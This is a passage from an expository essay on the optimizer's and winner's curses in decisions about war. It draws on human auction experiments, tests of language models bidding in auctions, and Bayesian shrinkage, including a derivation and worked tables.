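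Ni and colleagues also found that predictions were worst in movement phases, when units move and fight. Their most accurate model, given only its own player's orders, predicted the whole board correctly in 1.8 percent of these phases, compared with 40 percent of the phases in which players only withdrew beaten units or adjusted their forces. This gives some support to the idea that fighting is hard to forecast, but movement phases also include peaceful moves, and far more can change in them.

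Other strategy games suggest that language models misjudge how large an action's effects will be. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models to predict the effects of changes to a simulated world in which civilizations trade, form alliances and fight. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance. But in the main set of worlds, nine of the eleven estimated its size so badly that they would have scored better by predicting no effect. They tended to overreact, and shifted their forecasts as much for irrelevant changes as for relevant ones.

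An agent with this weakness might know that seizing a city would help it but be unable to tell whether the gain was worth a war. However, the changes in that experiment were to things like a civilization's treasury or its attitude to its neighbors, and the models didn't choose among them. In the Diplomacy games, the models could choose how to play, but it was a war game with no option to settle.

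## Do people and language models allow for selection when they compete?

In the Diplomacy experiment, choosing among more orders raised the language model's predicted gains but not its actual ones. Economists can test whether people also fail to correct for selection in laboratory experiments, where the prize's true value is known. In most of these experiments, each player has one estimate and several rivals, so the danger is the winner's curse rather than the optimizer's curse. But avoiding either curse requires recognizing that the highest of several estimates is probably too high.

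### Auctions for jars of coins

*I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) reports the coin-jar auctions mentioned earlier, which were run with 419 business students at Boston University. Each student bid in four auctions, for the value of 800 pennies, 160 nickels, 200 large paper clips and 400 small ones. The researchers priced the large clips at four cents and the small ones at two, so every lot was worth $8, but the students didn't know this. The highest bidder in each auction paid their bid and received $8. Students also wrote their best estimate of each lot's value, and the closest estimate won $2.

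The average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost $2.01 on average. If the lots had been worth $5.13, the estimates would have been right on average, but the winners would have lost an average of $4.88 with the same bids.

The students bid well below their own estimates. They should have bid even lower when they were unsure of the value or had many rivals, but they hardly did. A student whose range of plausible values was a dollar wider bid only three cents less. The researchers told some students they had three rivals and others that they had as many as 25, with no detectable effect on individual bids.

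This experiment is weaker evidence than its averages suggest. A few very high bids pushed up the average winning bid, and in 22 of the 48 auctions the winning bid was below $8. The students also saw no results until the end, so they couldn't learn from them.

Later experiments gave bidders that chance. Kagel and Levin describe auctions in which bidders started with a cash balance and had to stop if they lost it all. After every auction, they saw all the bids and estimates and the true value. The researchers also told them the prize's lowest possible value, and anyone who bid that amount could not lose money.

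Beginners still did badly. In their first nine auctions, winners lost $2.57 on average, when correct bidding would have earned them $1.90. About 40 percent of the bidders went bankrupt. Overbidding was common, with 82 percent of winning bids higher than the prize's average value given that the bidder had the highest estimate. Professional bidders from the construction industry also suffered from the winner's curse.

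Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, tested people who had already taken part in at least one experiment with such auctions. With three or four bidders, they made an average profit of $4.32, compared with $7.48 for correct bidding. When the same people bid in groups of six or seven, they lost $0.54 on average, although correct bidding would have earned $4.82. They seem to have learned how far to lower their bids in a small group without learning why, so they didn't lower them enough in a larger one.

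Bidders may have partly understood selection but still bid high because they felt pressure to outbid more rivals. Kagel, Levin and Harstad (1995), in *Comparative Static Effects of Number of Bidders and Public Information on Behavior*, largely removed that pressure by using second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who understood the winner's curse would have bid less when they faced more rivals, but the actual bidders did not.

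People can improve with enough practice. In *First-Price Common Value Auctions* (Kagel, Levin and colleagues, 1989), experienced bidders made money on average, though far less than they could have. Part of the improvement came from the worst bidders going bankrupt, which raised the average without anyone learning. But some bidders do learn. *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information* (Kagel and Levin, 1999) reports that "super-experienced" bidders had largely overcome the winner's curse.

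Few governments could learn about war in this way. They fight too rarely, their wars differ too much, and nobody shows them the enemy's original estimates afterwards.

### Contests in which the losers also pay

In an auction, unlike a war, the losers pay nothing. Aycinena, Baltaduonis and Rentschler (2018), in *Valuation structure in incomplete information contests*, studied contests in which everybody pays. In each of 40 rounds, students at a university in Guatemala competed in groups of four. Each student chose how much to spend, and whoever spent the most won the prize, but nobody got their spending back.

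For 48 of the students, the prize was worth the same to all four contestants. Its value was an amount everyone knew plus the average of four random numbers between 0 and 50. Each contestant saw one of the four numbers.

Suppose the known amount is 25 and a contestant's number is 20. The other three numbers average 25 over many rounds, so the prize seems worth 25 + (20 + 75)/4, or 48.75. But if the contestant with the highest number usually spends the most, winning implies that the other three numbers are below 20. Those numbers average 10, so the prize is worth only 25 + (20 + 30)/4, or 37.5. A contestant who spends 45 loses money on average even when winning, and loses the whole 45 otherwise.

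Contestants spent more than this lower value 22 percent of the time, and 58 percent of winners did. When other students knew exactly what the prize was worth to them, only 4 percent of contestants and 12 percent of winners spent more than that. When the value was uncertain, overspending became less common over the 40 rounds but didn't stop. On average, the four contestants together spent about one and a half times what the prize was worth.

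These figures are what one would expect if people ignored what they could infer about the prize from winning, but the students who knew the prize's value lost just as much on average, about 5.7 experimental pesos per round. Those students overspent for some other reason, which probably affected the first group too. Aycinena and colleagues say they can't tell from their design whether neglect of selection caused the excessive spending.

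In a real war, the side that spends more can still lose, and the same was true of the contest in *Escalation in conflict games* (Konrad and Morath, 2019). In Munich, 422 participants competed in pairs for a prize of 450 points, and each player's chance of winning was proportional to their share of the pair's spending. In each stage, there was only a one in three chance that one of the two players would get the prize. If neither did, both faced new opponents in the next stage, for up to five stages.

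In one version of the game, players could take 60 points and leave after the first stage. Players who cared only about money, and expected the same of everyone else, should have stayed. In theory, each would spend 37.5 points per stage for a one in six chance of winning 450, which is worth 75 on average. That leaves an average profit of 37.5 points per stage, or about 90 over the rest of the game.

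About half of the players chose to leave anyway. Those who had spent little in earlier rounds were more likely to leave, and average spending was 23 percent higher in the later stages than in the first. The option to leave made the remaining conflict more intense because the players keenest to fight stayed.

If one member of a pair wanted to leave and the other didn't, a coin toss decided for both. Half of all players wanted to leave, so about a quarter of those who played on would have preferred to leave.

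This mostly selects for motivation rather than for lucky errors in an estimate. It can still mislead a player who judges future opponents by the first one, because opponents who stayed will fight harder on average.

But the players who stayed had also been luckier, on average, in their first opponent. Players were more likely to leave if that opponent had spent more than they had predicted, even though their next opponent would be drawn at random. A government could make the same mistake if it entered a second war because its first enemy had been unusually weak.

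The game also produced some evidence that aggressive people expect others to be aggressive. Players who spent a lot tended to predict that their opponents would too. This tendency weakened with experience but didn't disappear.

### When the uncertainty is about a probability

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle* (Ngangoué and Schotter, 2022). Ngangoué and Schotter point out that bidders in most earlier experiments were unsure how much a prize was worth. A state considering war may have a fair idea of what victory would be worth but be unsure of its chance of winning. They tested whether the winner's curse also occurs with this kind of uncertainty.

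In the main experiment, 107 students at New York University bid for lottery tickets in groups of four. Some knew the probability that a ticket would pay but had only an estimate of the amount, while others knew the amount but had only an estimate of the probability.

Suppose a ticket might pay 60 credits, and a bidder's estimate of the probability that it pays is 50 percent but could be wrong by up to 8 percentage points. The ticket is worth 30 credits at face value, but about 27 on average if the bidder has the highest of the four estimates. Now suppose a ticket pays 60 percent of the time, and the bidder's estimate of the payoff is 50 credits but could be wrong by up to 8. This ticket is also worth 30 credits at face value and about 27 on average to the bidder with the highest estimate. The two auctions are mathematically the same, so rational bidders who cared only about their average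 winnings would bid the same in both.

| | Payoff uncertain | Probability uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Median bid relative to the ticket's face value | +13.6 credits | −3.8 credits |
| Median bid relative to the theoretically correct bid | +16.5 credits | −0.8 credits |
| Winner's average loss | 24 credits | 10 credits |
| Chance that the winner had the highest estimate | 36% | 28% |

Students who were unsure of the payoff bid far too much, while those who were unsure of the probability bid almost exactly what they should in theory. Ngangoué and Schotter left out 16 students who kept making bids that could not pay off, 13 of them from the probability auctions. The difference between the two groups was large with or without these students.

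The winners of the probability auctions still lost 10 credits on average, even though the typical bid was about right. Only 28 percent of them had the highest estimate in their group, compared with the 25 percent expected if winners were picked at random. So they won mainly because they bid more than their information justified, not because their information was too favorable.

The highest bid can be too high even if the average bid is right. If four bids vary randomly around the correct level with a standard deviation of 14 credits (an invented figure), the highest is about 14 credits too high on average. Similarly, if governments judged their chances well on average but some made erratic decisions, the erratic ones would start a disproportionate share of the bad wars.

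Further experiments narrowed down why students overbid when the payoff was uncertain. When 104 other students priced the same tickets without rivals, they valued both kinds at close to their true average worth. Students overestimated uncertain payoffs only after they had competed in auctions. Bidders also correctly expected their rivals to bid high.

Ngangoué and Schotter suggest that competition may make people think about the best case. A bidder who wants to win can imagine a very large payoff, but imagining a high probability is less exciting because the ticket still can't pay more than the stated amount. Bidders given a probability may also be forced to calculate, since they have to multiply it by the payoff to get a bid in credits. The researchers say both explanations still need testing.

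If the result carries over to war, a leader who focuses on the probability of victory may be less overoptimistic than one who focuses on what victory would bring. But the students had an easier task than a general staff does, because the computer gave them a range that was certain to contain the true probability, and they only had to use it properly. The officials in Friedman's study had to estimate probabilities themselves, and they were far too confident. Governments may also be unsure of the costs of a war and the value of winning it, and the experiment suggests that competition inflates estimates of uncertain amounts.

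### Cursed reasoning

One explanation of the winner's curse is that people don't connect what their rivals do with what their rivals know. The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin developed this idea in 2005 and called the resulting behavior "cursed." A cursed bidder may correctly predict how often rivals will bid low, but doesn't realize that they bid low because they had less favorable information.

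People can make this mistake to different degrees. In the earlier dice game, Alice and Bob play only if both agree, and the higher number wins. Suppose playing costs each of them 0.1. A fully cursed Alice knows how often Bob agrees to play, but when he does, she thinks he is equally likely to have any number from 1 to 6. A partly cursed Alice values playing at a weighted average of what it would be worth if that were true and what it is actually worth. The table shows what happens if Bob is equally cursed.

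| Weight on the mistaken value | Numbers they play with | Rounds in which they play | Average gain each expects, before the cost | Average gain each gets, before the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3% | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 5 or 6 | 11% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 4, 5 or 6 | 25% | 0.50 | 0 |

Halving the mistake prevents most of the contests, but the players are almost as overoptimistic in the few that remain. Any weight above 0.12 makes them play with a 6. A small amount of cursed reasoning could therefore explain why opponents who seem rational sometimes fight when both would do better to refuse. If either player could start the contest alone, the same mistake would make them too timid, as it did in the earlier version of the game.

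Bazerman and Samuelson published their coin-jar experiment in a journal of conflict research and ended with advice for people in conflicts. They recommended imagining that you have won and asking what you would learn from winning, a step that a cursed reasoner neglects.

Ngangoué and Schotter asked students who had already bid in 40 auctions to estimate a ticket's value, first from their own information and then supposing that they had the highest of the four estimates. The second answer should have been lower, but on average the two were practically the same. This happened with uncertain probabilities as well as uncertain payoffs, so even the students who bid well in the probability auctions had probably not worked out the effect of selection.

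Cursed reasoning can't fully explain this failure. The students didn't need to infer anything from their rivals' behavior, because they were asked to suppose that they had the highest estimate. They still didn't see that such an estimate would usually be too high. Students who answered the same questions before taking part in any auctions did somewhat better, lowering their estimates by about 1 credit, but the correct reduction averaged 1.7.

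The wording of the problem may matter. In other experiments that Ngangoué and Schotter cite, people made better decisions when researchers asked them to suppose they had won, as Bazerman and Samuelson advise. People may find it easier to see that a winning bid could have been lower than that the highest estimate is probably wrong.

Direct help worked better. The researchers told another 53 students that they had the highest estimate, and told them the ticket's average value in that case. Many of those with uncertain payoffs then bid less, though they still bid too much on average. They were competing against recorded bids from students without this help, so they had to bid high to win.

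Researchers have also proposed explanations that involve no error of reasoning, such as the thrill of winning or the fear of losing. The evidence for these is mixed, and they wouldn't explain why students who were paid for accuracy gave inflated estimates.

### Language models as bidders

Language models have no obvious reason to enjoy winning an auction, but they overbid too. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2026) tested five models under several sets of auction rules. In each auction, all the bidders were copies of the same model, and the researchers told each one to maximize its expected profit.

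Their most detailed results on the winner's curse are for OpenAI's GPT-4o, in auctions where the prize is worth the same to every bidder and the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o lost money on average with each number of bidders from four to seven.

| Bidders | Winner's average loss | Auctions in which the winner made a profit | Loss if all had bid their estimates | Implied reduction in bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
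| 4 | 2.54 | 24% | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 4.40 | 6% | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 5.46 | 4% | 14.3 | 8.8 |
| 7 | 5.55 | 0% | 15.0 | 9.5 |

The last two columns are calculated from the formula for the highest error, assuming that the bidder with the highest estimate wins and that estimates could be wrong by up to 20 in either direction, as in the study's main common-value experiments. On those assumptions, GPT-4o bid about 9 below its estimate however many rivals it had, but it needed to bid at least 12 below with four bidders and 15 below with seven to break even. The Boston students also lowered their bids but didn't lower them further when they had more rivals.

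GPT-4o did better in second-price auctions. On average, its winners made a profit of 1.30 with four bidders, roughly broke even with five and lost 2.83 with seven.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reasoned at length before bidding but still had trouble with selection. When it knew exactly what a prize was worth to it, its bids differed from the theoretically correct ones by less than 1.4 percent on average. When the prize had a common but uncertain value and the winner paid its own bid, the difference was 30 percent. The researchers calculated the two percentages on different scales, so the ratio between them isn't meaningful, but GPT-5-mini clearly made substantial errors in the common-value auctions and almost none in the others.

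It still did better than the other four models, which differed from the correct bids by 54 to 60 percent in the same common-value auctions. The researchers estimate that people differed by 48 percent, but they reconstructed that figure from published averages and warn against comparing its exact size with the models' results.

People's losses shrink with practice, but GPT-4o showed no sign of learning in a separate test by Shah and colleagues. It bid in 15 rounds of first-price and second-price auctions and saw the results of earlier rounds. Its bids were no closer to the correct ones at the end than at the beginning.

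All of these models are old by late 2026. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and GPT-5-mini from August 2025, and AI companies have since released much stronger models, which may handle the winner's curse better. But GPT-5-mini's results show that a model can bid almost perfectly when it knows what a prize is worth and still bid badly when it has to consider why its own estimate was the highest.

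## How Bayesian shrinkage corrects the estimates

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy for the optimizer's curse in the paper where they named it. Before choosing, the agent combines each estimate with what it already believed about options of that kind, then ranks the options by the combined values. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves every estimate towards the prior mean. It moves noisy estimates the furthest.

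Some websites that rank products by customer reviews do the same thing. The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) describes a beer-rating site that treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with one five-star review scored 3.78, and a beer with a hundred scored 4.88.

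### Deriving the correction

Call the true value of a war μ. Before seeing any estimate, the agent believes that μ follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation τ. It then receives an unbiased estimate V with noise σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible μ is now proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of getting the estimate V if that μ were the true value. With normal distributions, this product is proportional to

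exp[−(μ − m)²/2τ² − (V − μ)²/2σ²].

The first term makes values far from the prior mean less likely, and the second does the same for values far from the estimate. The result is another bell curve, so its average is at its peak, where the two terms balance:

(μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ².

Solving for μ gives the corrected value:

αV + (1 − α)m, where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight α is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences between wars. If τ and σ are equal, α is one half and the corrected value lies midway between the estimate and the prior mean. If σ is twice τ, α is one fifth.

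The beer site's rule is a version of this formula. It gives the average of *n* reviews a weight of *n*/(*n* + 10), which is correct if the variance of one reviewer's error is ten times the variance in true quality between beers.

### Why the disappointment disappears

In the earlier example of one war and one settlement, the prior mean was −1 and both τ and σ were 1. The corrected value is therefore half the estimate, minus 0.5. On average, wars estimated at +2 are worth +0.5, and wars estimated at +1 are worth zero.

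This holds for every possible estimate, so it still holds after the agent uses the estimates to select wars. If the agent fights only the wars with estimates near +2, it expects about +0.5 from them and gets about +0.5.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives the proof for any number of options. Let *k* be the option with the highest corrected value, and write μ̂ for corrected values. Then:

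E[μₖ − μ̂ₖ] = E[E(μₖ | V) − μ̂ₖ] = E[μ̂ₖ − μ̂ₖ] = 0

The inner average in the second expression covers only cases with the same set of estimates V. The agent makes the same choice in all of those cases, so *k* is fixed, and the average true value of option *k* is by definition its corrected value. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for each set of estimates, and so zero overall.

The same blog post shows that the correction also improves choices on average. Given any set of estimates, each option's corrected value is its average true value, so an agent that picks the option with the highest corrected value does at least as well on average as one that takes the estimates at face value.

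Shrinkage produces estimates that stay right on average after selection. Among options with the same corrected estimate, the true values average out to that estimate, and this still holds after the agent chooses an option by looking at the estimates. The original estimates are right on average only for a given true value, a property that selection destroys. This difference answers a reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* who objected that the correction only produces a new batch of estimates, so the agent should face the same problem again.

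Correcting the estimates makes them wrong on average for any unusually good or bad war. The correction lowers the average estimate for a war truly worth +1 from +1 to 0, and raises the average estimate for a war truly worth −3 from −3 to −2. A general with an excellent plan could fairly complain that the correction undervalues it. Smith and Winkler answer that the agent knows only the estimates when it chooses, not the true values, so it can't tell which plans deserve an exception.

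### Fewer wars, and better ones

The correction halves the agent's estimate and subtracts one half, so the agent in the example fights only if its original estimate is above +1. Otherwise, the corrected estimate is no better than the settlement. The agent now fights in 8 percent of crises instead of 24 percent. The wars it fights are worth +0.32 on average, as it expects, instead of −0.08.

In a thousand crises, the agent that shrinks its estimates fights about 79 wars, of which 52 turn out better than the settlement and 27 worse. The 161 wars it no longer fights would have been worse than settling by an average of 0.28. Compared with always settling, it gains 25 in total, whereas an agent that takes its estimates at face value loses 20.

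But the correction can't supply missing information. An agent with perfect information would gain 83. The corrected agent settles in 107 crises where fighting would have turned out better, up from 51 without the correction.

The next table uses the same prior and changes the noise.

| Estimate noise (σ) | Weight on the estimate (α) | Estimate needed to fight | Crises fought at face value | Crises fought with correction | Average payoff at face value | Average payoff with correction |
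|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 19% | 13% | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 24% | 8% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 33% | 1% | −0.51 | 0.16 |

An agent that takes its estimates at face value fights more often as they get noisier, whereas an agent that shrinks them toward its prior fights less often. When the estimates are very poor, the second agent relies mostly on its prior, under which war is usually worse than settling.

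The correction can also make an agent more likely to fight. If the prior mean were +1 instead of −1, the agent would fight whenever its estimate was above −1. This would happen in 92 percent of crises, compared with 76 percent for a face-value chooser, because the agent would disregard many of the negative estimates of wars that were worth fighting.

### When the correction changes the ranking

Suppose a government is comparing a war plan with a peace plan, and its prior for the value of each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its staff estimate the war plan's value at 3, with a noise of 2, and the peace plan's at 1.2, with a noise of 0.5.

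| Plan | Estimate | Noise (σ) | Weight (α) | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Peace | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

The war plan's original estimate is more than twice the peace plan's, but the peace plan is better after correction. The staff would have to estimate the war plan at more than 4.8 for its corrected value to be higher than the peace plan's.

The same reversal happens in the earlier example of the boxes of gold coins. If the chooser believed beforehand that boxes held about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, they would shrink their estimate for the box with the noisy label of 60 to about 49, and would choose the box with exactly 50 coins.

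A higher estimate can even lead to a lower corrected value. GiveWell considers an action with an estimated value of X and noise with a standard deviation of X. Under a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the corrected value is X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 1 is then corrected to 0.5, an estimate of 3 to 0.3, and an estimate of 10 to about 0.1. The corrected value falls in this example because the noise grows as fast as the estimate. If the noise stayed the same, a higher estimate would always mean a higher corrected value.

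If all the plans have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, the correction moves every estimate toward the prior mean by the same proportion, so the plans stay in the same order. The correction can still change the decision if the alternative is a settlement of known value, because that value has no noise and so isn't adjusted.

In the earlier example of a staff comparing a hundred war plans, the plans' true values had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 3. The best-looking plan had an average estimate of +6.93. Since α is 0.1, shrinkage lowers that to −0.21, which matches the average true value in the earlier table. The leader should still regard this plan as the best one, but should settle rather than use it.

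This calculation doesn't involve the number of plans. An estimate of +6.93 shrinks to −0.21 whether the staff compared one plan or a hundred, so a leader who knows the right prior doesn't need to ask how many the staff rejected. But the prior must describe all the plans the staff considered, not just the ones that reached the leader.

A better forecast and a better choice are therefore separate benefits. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish the error in the chosen option's estimate from regret, which they define as the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. Regret depends only on which option the agent picks. In their simulated experiments, picking the highest uncorrected estimate limited regret best, but other methods often gave better forecasts. The treatments they compared had similarly noisy estimates, so the result on regret doesn't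 carry over to a choice between a war plan with a noisy estimate and a well-understood peace.

### Two sides that both correct

Shrinkage can also remove mutual optimism. Suppose two countries estimate their own chances of winning a war at 0.7 and 0.6, and war would cost each of them 0.1 of the prize. The first country won't accept a settlement that gives it less than 0.6 of the prize, and the second won't accept less than 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, so no division of the prize satisfies both. They are incompatible because the estimated chances add up to 1.3, and the excess of 0.3 is larger than the joint cost of 0.2.

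Now suppose both know that countries like them win half the time on average, and that their estimates are as noisy as the true chances are varied. Each then moves its estimate halfway to 0.5. (This is only approximate, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1 and so can't be normally distributed.)

| | First country's chance | Second country's chance | Excess over 1 | Combined demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
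| At face value | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Both correct | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Only the first corrects | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Only the second corrects | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.05 |

If both countries correct their estimates, any settlement that gives the first country between 0.50 and 0.55 is better than war for both. If only the first country corrects, both would accept only an equal split, and each would be indifferent between that split and fighting. If only the second corrects, there is still no division that both would accept.

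The correction multiplies the excess by α, so in this example it makes a settlement possible whenever α is below two thirds. More shrinkage is needed when the losses from fighting are smaller. If each country's loss were only 0.05, α would have to be below one third, and halving the excess would not be enough.

Countries may fail to agree on a settlement even when one acceptable to both exists. Shrinkage can make a country reject an offer it would otherwise have accepted. Suppose a country estimates its chance of winning at 0.35 and its cost of fighting at 0.1 of the prize. It expects 0.25 from fighting, so it would accept an offer of 0.3. If shrinkage moves its estimate halfway to 0.5, it expects 0.325 from fighting and rejects the offer.

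### Learning the prior from many similar plans

In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) asks where the agent is supposed to get these probability distributions. One answer is to learn the prior from a large set of estimates of similar options, a method called empirical Bayes.

In the simplest version, the agent knows σ², the variance of the noise in its estimates. The variance of the estimates across many plans should be about τ² + σ², so subtracting σ² gives an estimate of τ². If the estimates of fifty plans have a variance of 5 and the noise has a variance of 4, τ² is about 1 and α is about one fifth. The agent uses the average of all fifty estimates as the prior mean. It takes this average before selecting any plan by its score, so unbiased errors should largely cancel out.

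A hierarchical model works similarly but also treats the prior mean as uncertain. In Smith and Winkler's version, the agent starts with a belief about the average option, revises it using the current estimates, and then shrinks each estimate towards a compromise between that initial belief and the average of the estimates. Gelman recounts in *The optimizer’s curse* that he, Rogard and Lu independently proposed a hierarchical model for their decision trees.

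The agent doesn't even have to assume a particular shape for the prior. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists use a result called Tweedie's formula, which can be written as

corrected value = V + σ² × (slope of log f at V).

Here *f* is the density of the estimates, roughly how common estimates of each size are. Among high estimates, higher ones are usually rarer, so the slope is negative there and the correction lowers them. If *f* is a normal curve, Tweedie's formula reduces to the shrinkage formula above. With enough estimates, geneticists can measure *f* directly without working out the prior.

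A prior learned from data can remove nearly all of the bias. van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, learned one from 18,368 medical trials and simulated a similar collection of trials in which they knew the true effects. Among the statistically significant results, the ordinary estimates overstated the size of the effect by 0.21 on average (on a scale where 0.2 to 0.5 counts as a small effect), while the Bayesian estimates understated it by 0.01.

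Shrinkage also reduced error in real experiments. At Meta, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, analyzed 167 online experiments, each paired with a replication. Standard shrinkage reduced the average error by 12 percent compared with taking the results at face value. A version that lets the amount of shrinkage vary more between experiments reduced it by 21 percent.

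### Correcting the gains from AI-written prompts

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, applied the correction to options that AI agents had generated. Their system improves the instructions, or system prompt, of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each cycle, AI agents study recent conversations, diagnose problems and write new versions of the prompt. After a clinical review, the company tests one to three of these against the current prompt on real users for about 48 hours. It adopts the version with the largest measured gain in the share of users who return the next day, unless that version fails a safety check or no version beats the current prompt.

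The company adopted seven new prompts over eight cycles. Their measured gains compounded to 29.4 percent, but each was the highest of a few noisy results. To correct for this selection, Zhu and colleagues learned a prior from all 19 prompts they had tested, including the rejected ones. The true gains had an estimated mean of 1.02 percent and a standard deviation of 1.88 percent, while the noise in a test averaged 3.05 percent.

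| Cycle | Measured gain | Noise (σ) | Weight (α) | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.0% | 0.12 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.32 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.15 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 2.4% | 0.37 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.38 | 1.3% |
| 7 | 3.1% | 2.2% | 0.43 | 1.9% |
| 8 | 6.5% | 3.1% | 0.27 | 2.5% |

The corrected gains compound to 13.2 percent, less than half the original figure. The first cycle's gain drops from second largest to fourth after correction because its test was so noisy. The fifth cycle's gain narrowly overtakes the eighth's.

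Including the rejected prompts was important because a prior learned only from the seven adopted prompts would have had a mean that was much too high. Those seven had an average measured gain of 3.8 percent. Leaving out the rejected prompts would have repeated the selection neglect of Jehiel's investors.

Zhu and colleagues checked the result by simulating the selection process many times and subtracting the average overestimate from each measured gain, which gave a total of 11.1 percent. The simulation used the same prior, so it isn't a fully independent check. The app's overall next-day return rate rose by 13.7 percent over the same period, but other changes to the app may have contributed. The 95 percent interval for the corrected total runs from 4.4 to 22.7 percent and doesn't account for uncertainty in the prior, which was based on only 19 prompts.

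The company chose prompts by their measured gains before the researchers made the correction, so the correction improved the forecast but did not affect the choices.

### Selection by somebody else

Shrinkage works because the agent selects using only the estimates it has already taken into account. Mudd and colleagues explain that if a company tests many different changes to a product and launches those that do well, Bayesian estimates of their effects need no further adjustment for selection. The estimates do need adjustment if the company tests the same change several times and uses only the successful tests to estimate its effect.

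A general staff could make the second mistake by commissioning three independent studies of the same war and showing the leader only the most favorable. Suppose the prior mean is −1 and τ and σ are both 1. If the leader shrinks the highest estimate as if it were the only one, the corrected value will still be 0.42 too high on average, because the two hidden studies contain evidence about the same war that the leader should have used. Hiding estimates of unrelated plans would not cause this bias.

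An auction creates the same difficulty because the rivals are estimating the value of the same prize. If that value has a prior mean of 0, and τ and σ are again 1, a bidder with an estimate of 2 should shrink it to 1 before the auction. If bidders with higher estimates bid more, the bidder should lower it again after winning.

| Number of bidders | Value after shrinkage alone | Value if the bidder's estimate was also the highest |
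|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.48 |

A bidder who made only the first correction would still suffer the winner's curse. How far the bidder should lower the estimate depends on the number of rivals, whereas a staff's correction is the same however many plans it compares.

The same applies to a war that needs both sides' consent. In the earlier dice game, Alice knows her own number exactly and knows the odds for Bob's, so shrinkage has nothing to correct. But she still has to adjust those odds for the fact that Bob agreed to play.

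## Where shrinkage fails and what can be used with it

Shrinkage removes the expected disappointment only if the agent has the right prior and knows how noisy its estimates are. Nobody deciding whether to fight a war has exact odds like the ones Alice had for Bob's die.

### A prior that is too wide or too narrow

In the example of one war and one settlement, the true payoff of war has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The table compares agents that face these crises but correct their estimates with different priors.

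| The agent's prior | Crises in which it fights | Average payoff it expects | Average payoff it gets | Total gain over 1,000 crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (mean −1, standard deviation 1) | 8% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 25 |
| Too wide (standard deviation 2) | 19% | 0.62 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Too narrow (standard deviation 0.7) | 2% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 12 |
| Mean too high (0 instead of −1) | 24% | 0.42 | −0.08 | −20 |

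The agent whose prior is too wide thinks payoffs vary more than they do, so it gives each estimate a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5. It still overestimates the payoff of the wars it chooses by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.92 for an agent that takes its estimates at face value, and it gains almost nothing by fighting them. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, people usually err in this direction, because they express their ignorance by choosing a prior that is flatter and wider than the true distribution.

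The agent with too narrow a prior fights only if its estimate is above about 2. In a thousand crises, it turns down 63 wars that would, on average, have been 0.21 better than settling. The 16 wars it fights go much better than it expects.

The last agent believes that the average war is exactly as good as settling, so it halves every estimate. Positive estimates stay positive when halved, so this agent fights the same wars as a face-value chooser but expects less from them.

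Mudd and colleagues set the prior mean at zero in practice, which is reasonable for small changes to an online product. When they simulated true means above zero, standard shrinkage performed worse as the gap grew, because it pulled good results down too far. For war, a prior mean of zero is more likely to be too high, since the average war is probably worse than settling.

### Which past wars should supply the prior?

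A prior based on past wars depends on which wars are counted. A Japanese planner in 1941 could have counted the wars Japan had declared, against China in 1894, Russia in 1904 and Germany in 1914, and found that Japan had been on the winning side in all three. Counting the wars since 1931 would have given one win out of three, because Japan had seized Manchuria but lost a border war with the Soviet Union in 1939 and still hadn't finished the invasion of China it began in 1937. None of these wars was against the United States, which Japan attacked in December 1941.

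Including other countries' wars in the list would reduce the influence of any single war, but it would also add wars that have little in common with the one under consideration. The share of wars won is also not quite the right measure, because the prior has to describe how much better or worse war is than the settlement available at the time, and a country can win a war and still end up worse off than if it had settled.

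The selection effect also distorts the record of past wars. In the example above, war is better than settling in 16 percent of crises. But among the wars fought by choosers who take their estimates at face value, 45 percent turn out better than settling, because the estimates contain some information. A country that based its prior on how often the initiators of wars had succeeded would repeat the mistake of Jehiel's investors.

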